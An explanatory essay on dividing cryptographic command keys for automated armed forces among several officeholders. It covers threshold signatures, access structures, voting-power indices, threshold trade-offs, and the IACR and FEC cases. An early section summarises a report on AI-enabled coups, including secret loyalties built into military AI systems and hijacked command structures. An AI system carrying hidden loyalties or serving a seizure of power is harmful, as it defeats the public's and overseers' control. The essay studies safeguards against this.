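# Dividing Command Keys for Automated Armed Forces Among Executive, Legislative, Judicial and Military Officeholders

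## What is a command key share, and why divide command of automated forces?

A command key share is one officeholder's part of the cryptographic authority needed to make a military order valid. It applies to automated forces, meaning weapons and military units that carry out orders without soldiers who could refuse them. If a country divided command of such forces by key, its machines would act on an order only after several officeholders had signed it. No state is known to do this, but the elements are familiar. In the 1970s, cryptographers worked out how to split a secret among several people. Nuclear crews have long followed rules that prevent any one person from acting alone, and many constitutions require more than one institution to agree before the country goes to war.

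Suppose seven people, called holders, have shares: the president, the defense secretary, the Speaker of the House, the Senate leader of the party opposed to the president, a judge, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US military officer) and a state governor. If any four can make an order valid, the council has a threshold of 4 of 7, or in general k of n. Any group whose joint approval is enough is an approving set, and any group that can stop an order by withholding approval is a blocking set. With a threshold of 4 of 7, four refusals block an order because only three possible signatures remain. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals, so with a threshold of 5 of 7, three are enough. Rules can also be more complex than a count, for example by requiring that the judge be among the four.

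### How several people sign one order

A digital signature starts from a pair of numbers. The private key is a very large secret number. The public key comes from it by a calculation that is easy to do and, for any ordinary computer, hopeless to reverse. (A large quantum computer could reverse the calculation behind the commonest schemes, so a military system would need one designed to resist it.) Signing an order then goes like this:

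1. An official writes the order as a file, with a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody can send an old order again.
2. The official's device condenses the file into a short fingerprint, which comes out differently if even one character changes.
3. The device combines the fingerprint with the private key. The result is the signature.
4. The receiving machine, which stores the public key, runs a check on the order and the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that text.

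A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that the right person used it, that they did so willingly, or that the order is lawful. A machine that checks only signatures leaves it entirely to the signers to judge whether the order is lawful.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key that uses school geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A straight line is chosen that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and the holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the 7. The first and second, for example, compute 2 × 10 − 13. A single point is compatible with every possible key, so one holder alone learns nothing about it. To require k holders, the method replaces the line with a curve of degree k − 1,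 which at least k points are needed to determine. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number.

If the holders pooled their shares, though, the complete key would sit on some device, and whoever controlled that device could sign anything. A threshold signature avoids this. In the widely used Schnorr signature scheme, the signature contains the number s = r + c·x, where x is the private key, c is a number computed from the order, and r is a random number used once. The holders have shares of both x and r. Each computes r + c·x with their own shares, and a combiner adds the results using the same weights that recover the secret (twice the first minus the second, in the example). The sum is the s that the complete key would have produced, so nobody has to assemble the key. A partial signature on one order is useless for another.

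In a threshold signature scheme, the finished signature normally looks the same whichever k holders took part, which matters more for politicians than for banks. A country that wants to know afterward who approved an operation would need to keep a separate log or have its machines check k individual signatures instead.

### The soldiers who could refuse

People who seize governments by force have needed other people to fight for them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A follow-up, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, says that South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 probably averted something worse. Machines that obey whoever holds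 command would remove the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse. A plotter would not need to wait until the whole army was automated, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

The 2025 report describes four routes to a coup with military AI. Makers could build a secret loyalty into the systems, hackers could take them over, or someone could build a private force quickly and in secret. In the fourth route, which Forethought calls a flawed command structure, the systems openly obey one person, who orders a coup. Dividing the command key directly addresses only this fourth route. It would do little to stop a hacker who can replace the public key stored in the machines.

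According to the report, a force with this defect might be deployed because the defect would look like ordinary obedience. A head of state is often formally the head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand that the machines follow orders. Engineers would find it hard to specify when a machine should refuse, especially in a constitutional crisis where different authorities disagree about the law. At the time of the report, military AI followed instructions, and its human operators were left to judge whether those instructions were legal. In a war scare, a badly vetted system may also seem better than none. In one of the report's scenarios, robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first.

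These arguments concern forces far more automated than any country had in 2025. The historical claim that coups need cooperation is better supported than the forecast that militaries will deploy large numbers of obedient machines without safeguards.

Forethought proposes two ways to divide command. The first keeps the existing hierarchy but has different autonomous systems report to different people. Each junior officer commands a small group of machines, so a general who wants many machines must go through many humans. This leaves the power to refuse orders roughly where it has always been, but sacrifices some coordination. The second lets large groups of systems act together but requires several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for larger changes in strategic objectives and possibly a court that could veto unlawful orders. This preserves coordination but moves the power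 to refuse up to a handful of named people, so much depends on who they are. Forethought specifies little beyond "multiple high-ranking officials", which could mean three generals chosen by the same president.

The authors call these recommendations preliminary and say they are significantly uncertain about which rules would work. They also warn that overcautious rules would be burdensome, which would make it easier for a power-seeking leader to remove them. In the follow-up, Forethought only lists multi-party authorization and limits on how much autonomous force one human can command among the ideas it would like more people to think through.

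### Who must approve an order in the United States

Under federal law, the chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary, then to the combatant commanders, who direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. No one has to countersign the president's orders, and the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Congress can refuse funding and courts can hear cases afterward, but an order is valid without approval from either.

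Recent changes have mostly concerned speed and organization. In a memorandum signed on June 5, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The current version of the directive dates from January 2023. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating its definitions instead of replacing them. No finished rewrite appears to have been published by early December. The executive branch issued both the memorandum and the directive and can withdraw either at any time.

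The Pentagon wants to put its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and October 1, 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs an act of Congress. If Congress doesn't pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Senate Armed Services Committee has recommended its own robotics command, which Liang describes as working through the other combatant commands when its systems go into operation. The difference matters because a headquarters that only trains and equips drone units has less power than one that also sends them into action.

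The committee's recommendation is part of the annual defense bill, which also contains the main attempt to write rules for military AI into law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later, Brest (2026) wrote in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* that Republicans had a couple of weeks to pass what they could before losing their majority. The bill does not seem to have become law by early December, and negotiators could still change any of its AI provisions.

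Several senators had introduced their own bills before the committee wrote its text. The comparison below draws on Liang, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), and Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act).

| Rule or bill | Human requirement | Part for Congress or the courts in approving force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", without a clear definition | None |
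| Defense bill, Senate committee text | Commanders or operators can supervise, intervene and stop; AI may not decide a nuclear launch | None |
| Defense bill, House text | Pentagon must update the directive to cover human responsibility and intervention | None |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | One designated commander has ultimate control | None |
| Coons-Reed bill | Level of human judgment depends on the risk to life | Congress can object to the use of certain exempted systems |
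| Gillibrand bill | Humans review uncertain or anomalous outputs | None; Congress receives notice, sometimes late |

So the rules keep a human in charge, but none makes an order conditional on the consent of a legislator or judge. The Coons-Reed exemption comes closest, as it would free some weapons from legal and review requirements if the defense secretary finds them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, humans supervise them continuously, and Congress does not object after being notified of their intended use. Congress would then have a say over a category of weapon, but not over individual orders.

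The HALO Act would require joint sign-off by named officials before a weapon enters formal development. Two under secretaries of defense (for policy and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to "jointly verify" that its design keeps a commander in control. All three serve in the executive branch, and they would be approving a design rather than an operation. For operations, the act would instead give a single officer "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control," so that somebody answers for every strike. That is a sensible response to unlawful killing by machine, but it doesn't help when the accountable officer is attempting a coup or obeying a president who is. Gillibrand's bill, as Just Security describes it, relies on documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI, which would do more to help investigators than to stop an order.

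### Always and never

Adding approvers can also keep forces from carrying out a legitimate order. Nuclear planners have faced this problem for decades, because their weapons must always work when legitimate authority orders their use and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one demand tends to hurt the other. For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue crew from arming a bomb also stops a loyal crew if an enemy destroys its headquarters before anyone can send the code. Giving crews the code in advance solves that problem but allows a rogue crew to arm the bomb.

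The "never" failure of a divided command key is that enough holders sign a wrongful order, one that is unlawful or serves a seizure of power. The "always" failure is that too few sign a lawful order that the country's defense requires, which can be because holders disagree, cannot be reached, or have lost their keys. Requiring more signatures reduces the first risk but increases the second. If one signature of seven were enough, any holder could turn the army on the capital, but if all seven had to sign, an enemy could paralyze the country's forces by killing or bribing one holder.

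Nuclear weapons raise the same tension, but their safeguards are not a suitable remedy here. Nuclear locks and two-person rules mostly guard against people below the president, and under them a president's order is legitimate by definition. In a flawed command structure, the problem starts with the person at the top, whom those safeguards exempt.

Automated forces would also act constantly, whereas a nuclear launch would be a single enormous decision. Just Security notes that the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign in Iran, or more than one every minute and a half. No council could sign for each of them. Key holders would have to approve broader orders that fix a place, a period and a set of permitted targets, and the machines would have to stop at those limits, much as the HALO Act would require of autonomous weapons. The tightness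 of the limits would then matter about as much as the number of holders who sign. For example, if four holders signed an order to keep the peace in the capital for 90 days by whatever means the president thinks fit, they would lose most of the protection that dividing the key is supposed to provide.

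## How can a constitutional bargain be written as a rule about keys?

Constitutions already contain the kind of rule that a divided key needs. In the United States, a bill becomes law if majorities of both houses and the president approve it, or if two-thirds of both houses do. The Mathematics Democracy Institute starts from this rule when it calculates the president's power over legislation. An access structure is a similar rule for a key, listing every set of officeholders whose approval is enough to use it. Cryptographers worked out in the 1980s how to divide a key to match almost any such list, so mathematics places few limits on the drafters of a command rule, whose main difficulty is agreeing on which sets to list.

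### Shares that count for more

Shamir's basic method treats all holders alike. He meant it for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate, but who could paralyze the group if each had a veto. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir also suggested giving some holders more points on the curve so that they count for more. In his example, signing a company check requires three points. The president holds three, each vice president two, and each other executive one.

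Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is y = 7 + 2x + x². Any three points on the curve determine it. The president holds the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. The president can therefore recover the key alone by computing 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. A vice president who holds the heights at 4 and 5 (31 and 42) needs help from an executive who holds the height at 6 (55). Together they compute 15 × 31 − 24 × 42 + 10 × 55 = 7. The multipliers depend only on which points the signers hold.

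Extra points work well where rank can make up for numbers, but many constitutional bargains are between parties who cannot stand in for each other. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, gives the example of a treaty under which an action needs the approval of two members of an American team and two of a Russian one, so three Americans and one Russian could not authorize it. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, called such schemes compartmented. To build one, a designer can pick two random numbers that add up to the key and give one to each team, which then splits its number so that any two of its members can recover it.

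Military command needs a rule that lets officers of different ranks act together. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons imagines a missile that any two colonels or any three majors can launch. If the colonels and the majors had separate schemes, one colonel and two majors could not launch it, which Simmons thought no army would accept. Shamir's method solves this by giving each colonel three points and each major two, and requiring six for a launch. Simmons disliked the method because it makes the most senior people responsible for the most secret information, at a time when officers might have to memorize it. This objection is weaker if a device stores the points.

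A bargain can also provide for emergencies. In another of Simmons's examples, a missile battery has a dozen officers who cannot launch in normal times, even if they pool everything they hold. When an attack threatens, their commander sends them one more number, and from then on any two of them can launch. When the alert ends, the launch code has to change, or any two officers could still launch. A country could prepare reserve shares for successors in the same way. But whoever controlled the activating number could change who commands, so that number would need to be divided too.

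### Almost any rule will work

In 1987, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to divide a secret according to any monotone access structure. An access structure is monotone if adding holders to an approving set always produces another approving set. If the president, the Speaker and the judge are enough, then so are those three and a governor.

A padlock puzzle shows why a constitutional bargain can be written as a rule about keys. Shamir's paper opens with this textbook problem, in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. The method is to find every group that should be kept out but could open the cabinet if any one other person joined, fit a lock for each, and give a key to everybody outside that group. Any group that should be kept out faces at least one lock it cannot open.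 An approving set can open every lock because it always includes somebody from outside each excluded group. For a threshold of 4 of 7, the same method takes 35 locks and 20 keys per holder. The cryptographic version replaces the locks with random numbers that add up to the secret, and the keys with copies of those numbers.

*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) presents a method that is usually more efficient. It writes the rule as a formula built from "and", "or" and "any k of these", then passes the secret down through the formula. At an "and", the secret splits into random numbers that add up to it, one for each side. At an "or", each side receives the same number. At "any k of these", Shamir's method splits the secret.

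They also proved that extra points alone cannot express every rule. Suppose A and B together should be enough, and so should C and D, but no other pair. At least one member of each pair, say A and C, must then hold at least half the threshold. But that means A and C can reach the threshold together, which the rule forbids.

With known methods, some rules for large groups require very large shares. According to *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023), shares in the best general method known grow roughly as 2 to the power 0.585n, where n is the number of holders. Nobody has proved that such growth is unavoidable. The hardest examples in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (2026) need shares whose total size grows as n², which the paper presents as an improvement on earlier lower bounds. The gap between these two growth rates could matter to a legislature with hundreds of members, but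 hardly to a small council. Seven holders can choose from about 2.4 trillion monotone rules, and the padlock method never needs more than 35 numbers, or about a kilobyte, for any of them.

These constructions only add numbers and multiply them by known weights, so they also work for threshold signatures. If the machines checked individual signatures instead, each machine's software would have to contain the rule, and anyone able to alter the software could alter the rule.

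However, a veto, which is a common constitutional device, cannot be written this way, because officeholders can use their shares to consent but not to object. Under a rule such as "any four may approve unless the judge objects", whoever collects the signatures could leave the objection out. Forethought's suggestion of a court that could veto unlawful orders would therefore have to become a requirement that the court sign. An unavailable judge would then block orders that would have gone through under a true veto.

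### Three rules for seven holders

The council of seven, from the president to the governor, is an invented example. The three versions of its rule below show how much effect a small change can have.

Under the equal rule, any four keyholders can approve an order. Of the 35 possible groups of four, 15 exclude the president, so any of those 15 could send the forces into action against the wishes of the commander in chief. Many people who favor a check on the president would probably not want that.

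The president rule requires approval from the president and any three of the other six holders, so those six cannot issue an order without the president. The smallest groups that can approve an order have four members, and there are 20 of them. Points can express the same rule if the president holds four, everyone else holds one, and an order needs seven, because the other six have only six points in total. Another method gives every holder a single number of the same length. The key is split into two numbers that add up to it. The president holds one, and the second is divided among the other six so that any three of them can reconstruct it.

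The branch rule requires approval from at least four key holders, including at least one from each branch of the federal government. The president, the defense secretary and the chairman count as executive, the Speaker and the opposition leader as legislative, and the judge as judicial. The governor belongs to no federal branch but counts toward the four. Fifteen different groups of four satisfy the rule.

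No allocation of points can produce the branch rule. Under that rule, the president, defense secretary, Speaker and judge can approve together, and so can the chairman, opposition leader, governor and judge. If the Speaker and the chairman trade places, the first group has no legislator and the second has no member of the executive, so neither can approve. But the two groups' combined points are unchanged, so they cannot both have reached the threshold before the swap and both fall short after it. The rule is easy to implement with Benaloh and Leichter's formulas, which split the key into four numbers. The first is divided among all seven holders so that any four can reconstruct it. The judge receives the second, each executive holder gets a copy of the third, and both legislators get a copy of the fourth, so nobody has to keep more than two numbers.

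### Measuring power

The number of points a holder has is a poor guide to power. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this observation to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who worried that large states voting as blocs would have more power than their numbers of representatives suggested. Two measures have since become standard. Both assume that every member votes yes or no. This assumption doesn't fit the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass, but it fits signatures well, because a missing signature has the same effect whatever the reason.

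Shapley and Shubik proposed one of the measures in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, the holders sign one after another, and every sequence is equally likely. The holder whose signature makes the order valid is pivotal, and a holder's Shapley-Shubik index is the proportion of sequences in which that holder is pivotal. Under the president rule, the president is pivotal when at least three others have already signed, that is, when the president signs fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh. The president's index is therefore 4/7. The other six holders are interchangeable and divide the remaining 3/7 equally, so each has 1/14.

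The Banzhaf index takes its name from John Banzhaf, a lawyer who proposed it in 1965, though Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946. It ignores sequence. The other six holders can say yes or no in 64 combinations, and the index is the proportion of these in which the remaining holder's signature decides the outcome. The president's signature decides whenever three or more of the others agree, which is true of 42 combinations, or 66%. The Speaker's decides only when the president and exactly two of the other five agree. That is true of 10 combinations, or 16%, and the same goes for everyone else. (Many writers rescale these figures to add up to one, which makes them 41% and 10%.)

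| Rule | Smallest approving sets | Who can block | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 | Any four | 14% each | 31% each |
| President | 20 | The president; any four others | President 57%, others 7% each | President 66%, others 16% each |
| Branch | 15 | The judge; both legislators; all three executive holders; any four | Judge 53%, legislators 13% each, executive holders 6% each, governor 4% | Judge 56%, legislators 22% each, executive holders 13% each, governor 9% |

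Seven people can each hold one number of the same length while one of them has eight times the power of any other on the Shapley-Shubik index, because that person is indispensable. The branch rule has a similar effect, which its drafters might not intend. Because the judiciary has only one holder, the judge can block everything and has about nine times the president's power, even though the rule sounds like the separation of powers. Shapley and Shubik warned about this sort of hidden bias. Adding more judges, any of whom could supply the judicial approval, would reduce it.

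A single figure can also combine the power to start a war with the power to stop one. The sociologist James Coleman separated these in 1971, as Felsenthal and Machover recount. His "power to prevent action" is the chance that a holder could have stopped an order the council approved. Under the president rule, this is 100% for the president and 24% for each other holder. His "power to initiate action" is the chance that a holder's signature would have passed an order that failed. Under the same rule, this is 49% for the president and 12% for each other holder. Under the equal rule, both figures are 31% for everybody.

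The president rule does not make a coup by the president easier, because the president needs three accomplices under either rule. The figures differ because the indices average over all possible orders, including those the president opposes, which are the only orders on which the two rules differ. The branch rule also requires three accomplices, but they must include the judge and a legislator.

The two indices also rest on different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over a decision, while the Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. The Banzhaf index seems to fit a needed order better, since defending the country affects everyone, whether they signed or not. A coup is closer to dividing a prize. Shapley wrote of voting games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff", and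 people who sign a wrongful order may well expect offices or money in return.

Neither index handles vetoes very well. If all seven holders had to sign, each could stop any order, yet each would have a Banzhaf index of only 1/64. Each holder's Shapley-Shubik index would be 1/7, the same as under the equal rule. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) sets out five conditions that a measure should satisfy when some voters have vetoes. The Banzhaf index fails four and the Shapley-Shubik index fails two. Abizadeh and Vetta's own measure satisfies all five.

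### What the indices leave out

Both indices use only the formal rule. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that the indices ignore what members want and who sets the agenda. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that ignoring preferences is deliberate. Governments and alliances change, and a constitution should not be tailored to those that exist when it is written.

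That is a reasonable defense for the European Union, but it is weaker for a command council. Every president chooses the defense secretary, so the tie between the two offices lasts as long as the rule does. Banzhaf's index treats their decisions as independent tosses of a fair coin. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it, finding that it predicts too many close results in large electorates. The error would not be the same size in a council of seven, but officials who share a party or an employer are still unlikely to decide independently.

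The indices also don't account for pressure, so a holder whose family is under threat has the same index as one who is free to refuse. Cryptography helps a little with bribery. Farràs and Guiot (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*, extend a method for identifying people who sell their shares so that it covers general access structures. If several corrupt holders build a device that recovers the secret, an investigator can test the device and trace it to at least one of them. But the method can't identify a holder who takes a bribe and then signs in the normal way, because that holder has not sold a share and the signature looks like any other.

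Finally, whoever drafts an order has extra power, because the others can only sign it or refuse. When the enemy is close, the drafter can offer a broad order and count on people who would have preferred a narrower one to sign anyway. The right to draft can even change how the rule works. Suppose the council uses the equal rule, but only the president may submit orders. The other six never receive an order that the president opposes, and any order they do receive needs three of their signatures. This is the president rule in practice, although every holder has an equal share and the index still gives each of them 1/7.

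## How many approvals should an order need?

The harm from a high threshold depends on how well the keyholders can tell wrongful orders from needed ones and on how often one of them is unavailable.

### The arithmetic of thresholds

Suppose each of n holders approves an order with probability p, and no holder's decision affects another's. The order goes through if at least k approve, and the chance of that is:

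P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. Each term is the chance that exactly i holders approve.

Suppose each holder in the council of seven independently approves a wrongful order with probability 0.1 and a needed one with probability 0.9. With a threshold of 4, a wrongful order passes if four or more holders approve it. The chance of exactly four approvals is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26%, and including five, six and seven approvals raises the total to only 0.27%. The table gives the results for other thresholds and for a council with members missing.

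| Threshold | Wrongful orders passed | Needed orders passed | One holder missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.9% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 97.4% | 88.6% | 59.0% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 85.0% | 53.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 47.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns also refer to needed orders. Requiring unanimity blocks nearly every wrongful order, but it also blocks more than half of the needed ones, even though each holder judges correctly nine times in ten. If one holder loses a key, no order can be approved.

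Holders may also be unreachable at random. If each can be reached 80% of the time, the chance that a given holder signs a needed order falls from 90% to 72%. In that case, 89.8% of needed orders pass with a threshold of 4, 69.2% with a threshold of 5, and 10% if approval must be unanimous.

These probabilities are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If holders judge correctly only 70% of the time, a threshold of 4 passes 12.6% of wrongful orders and blocks the same percentage of needed ones. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts the wrongful orders passed to 2.9% but increases the needed orders blocked to 35%. The model also assumes that holders decide independently, which members of the same party may not do.

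A plotter may also get more than one attempt. If a president submits 20 different wrongful orders and the holders judge each one afresh, the chance that at least one passes is about 5% when an order needs 4 approvals and 0.4% when it needs 5. An honest commander can also resubmit a needed order, but may not have time.

### Two theories of the best threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many approvals a member of a group would want to require before the group could act. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they answered that the best threshold is the one that minimizes the sum of two costs. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions others make without their consent. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone whom a decision would hurt can refuse.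 Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the threshold, and rise steeply near unanimity, because the last people to agree know that nothing can happen without them and can hold out for a better deal.

Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational person would always want everyone's consent if reaching agreement took no time or effort. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call that time and effort the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

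Requiring more approvals slows a command council down. Suppose all seven holders are willing to sign, their replies arrive at random, and each takes ten minutes on average. The fourth signature then arrives after about 8 minutes on average, and the seventh after about 26. Requiring more approvals also leads to more bargaining. If all seven had to sign, the opposition leader could demand an unrelated concession in return for a signature, and a foreign government could block an order by bribing only one holder. Poland's parliament had this weakness when any single member could veto its decisions.

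Under the theory, decisions that could do people very serious harm should need close to unanimous approval, and turning an army on its own citizens is clearly such a decision. But the political scientist Douglas Rae objected in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that people can also suffer when a group fails to act. If an enemy invades and one holder refuses to sign, the whole country suffers because the order never took effect. Taking that harm into account brings the best threshold back down.

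Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, also economists, studied honest mistakes rather than conflicts of interest. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two ways for fallible managers to screen projects. In a hierarchy, the second manager sees only what the first has approved, and a project needs both approvals. In a "polyarchy", as they call it, either manager can approve a project alone. With the probabilities used for the council, a two-manager hierarchy approves 1% of wrongful orders and 81% of needed ones, while a two-manager polyarchy approves 19% and 99%. Which is better depends on the mix of good and bad projects and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

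In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees, in which every member reviews the project and a set number must approve. A hierarchy of seven makes the same decisions as a committee of seven that requires unanimity, but takes less work. The first reviewer rejects most wrongful orders, so on average only 1.1 people read each one. But a needed order has to wait for up to seven decisions in a row. Committee members can all review an order at once, which suits a military emergency better.

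We can use the same approach to work out how far to move the threshold when one error is much worse than the other. Raising it from 4 to 5 affects only orders that get exactly four approvals, which are 2.3% of needed orders and 0.26% of wrongful ones. If needed and wrongful orders are equally common, the change blocks nine needed orders for every wrongful order it stops, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful order does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a needed one. Going from 5 to 6 is worthwhile only if it does more than 729 times as much harm, and going from 6 to 7 only if it does more than 59,049 times as much.

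Wrongful orders are presumably much rarer than needed ones. If there is one for every hundred needed orders, these ratios are a hundred times larger, and a threshold of 5 makes sense only if a wrongful order is more than 900 times as harmful as blocking a needed one. That is conceivable if the wrongful order is for a coup, which may be permanent, and the council can revise and sign the typical blocked order the next day. It is much less plausible if the blocked order is the response to an invasion. Even large differences in harm therefore justify only one or two extra signatures, as long as the holders are reliable. If holders are right 70% of the time and the two kinds of order are equally common, a ratio of only 2.3 is enough to justify going from 4 to 5, and 69 is enough to justify unanimity.

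### Three cryptologists and one lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading professional body for cryptographers, had to cancel an election in 2025 because one person lost a key. Its members had voted for directors and officers through Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

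The association had required all three trustees' keys so that no two trustees could secretly work together to read individual votes. But if each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, requiring all three keys fails 5.9% of the time, while requiring any two fails about 0.1% of the time. The association required only two of the three keys for the rerun and adopted clearer written procedures. Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee.

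The rerun opened on November 21 and closed on December 20, according to the IACR (2025), so the mistake delayed the result by about a month. A country under attack could not wait a month to repeat a decision. However, a military can replace a lost key by installing a new public key in its machines and issuing new shares, whereas the encrypted ballots were useless without the lost key. But whoever can install a new key can replace the whole council, so the country would have to divide that power as carefully as command itself. It is safer to find out about a lost key early, for example by having every holder sign a harmless test message each week.

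### Four votes out of six

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has a much longer record with a high threshold. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three of them. Most important decisions need four votes, so when the seats are split evenly, neither party can act without votes from the other. The requirement stays at four votes even when seats are empty.

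Deadlock became much more common even though the rule did not change. In the four years ending in 2007, commissioners deadlocked on 1% of 2,600 enforcement votes, according to The Washington Times (2012). In the next four years, they deadlocked on more than 13% of a much smaller number of cases. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), a former commissioner's office counted deadlocks in 30% of enforcement matters in 2016.

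A later count, made by the commission in 2023, used a different measure. It covered 451 closed cases that commissioners had discussed in private session since April 2019. In 64% of them, there was at least one vote in which neither side got four votes, but only 14% split on every vote of substance. In a response to Congress, the three Republican commissioners argued that even these figures exaggerated the problem (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses of Vice Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*). Commissioners often propose motions they expect to lose, and the count leaves out 168 cases they settled without a discussion. Including those cases lowers the figures to 46.7% and 10.3%, which are probably a better guide to how often the commission fails to reach a decision.

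AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) reports that by 2024 one Democrat on the commission was voting with the three Republicans to loosen limits on campaign money. That one member made the four-vote threshold easy to reach. The number of votes required is a poor guide to how a council will behave unless one also knows who its members are.

Vacancies have done more damage to the Federal Election Commission than disagreement has. According to Sam Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2025), the commission has had too few members to act four times. The first three periods lasted six months in 2008, about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and roughly six months later in 2020. The fourth began in 2025, after one Republican resigned in January, President Trump dismissed a Democrat (who disputes his power to do so), and another Republican left at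 the end of April, leaving three members. A third Republican resigned in October.

The staff could still review reports and accept complaints, but the commission could not resolve enforcement cases, make rules or issue advisory opinions. When a political committee sued over the delay in handling its complaint, the commission filed a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). By December 2026, it had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). On December 7, the Senate was preparing to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, whose confirmation would bring the commission back to four members.

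In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026), the commission's chair, wrote that it should ideally have six members, "but we'll take four". Important decisions need four votes, so a commission of four has to make them unanimously. If each member independently approved a good proposal with probability 0.9, a full commission would pass 98.4% of good proposals and a commission of four would pass 65.6%.

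The FEC is an imperfect comparison for a command council because campaign finance cases take months or years, and existing law stays in force while the commission can't act. Politicians would have a stronger reason to fill a vacancy on a command council, since military paralysis could do far more harm in a single night. But in the model, absences happen by chance, while at the FEC they resulted partly from choices by the president and the Senate. A president could likewise deliberately paralyze a command council by leaving seats empty.

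### Spares, deputies and falling thresholds

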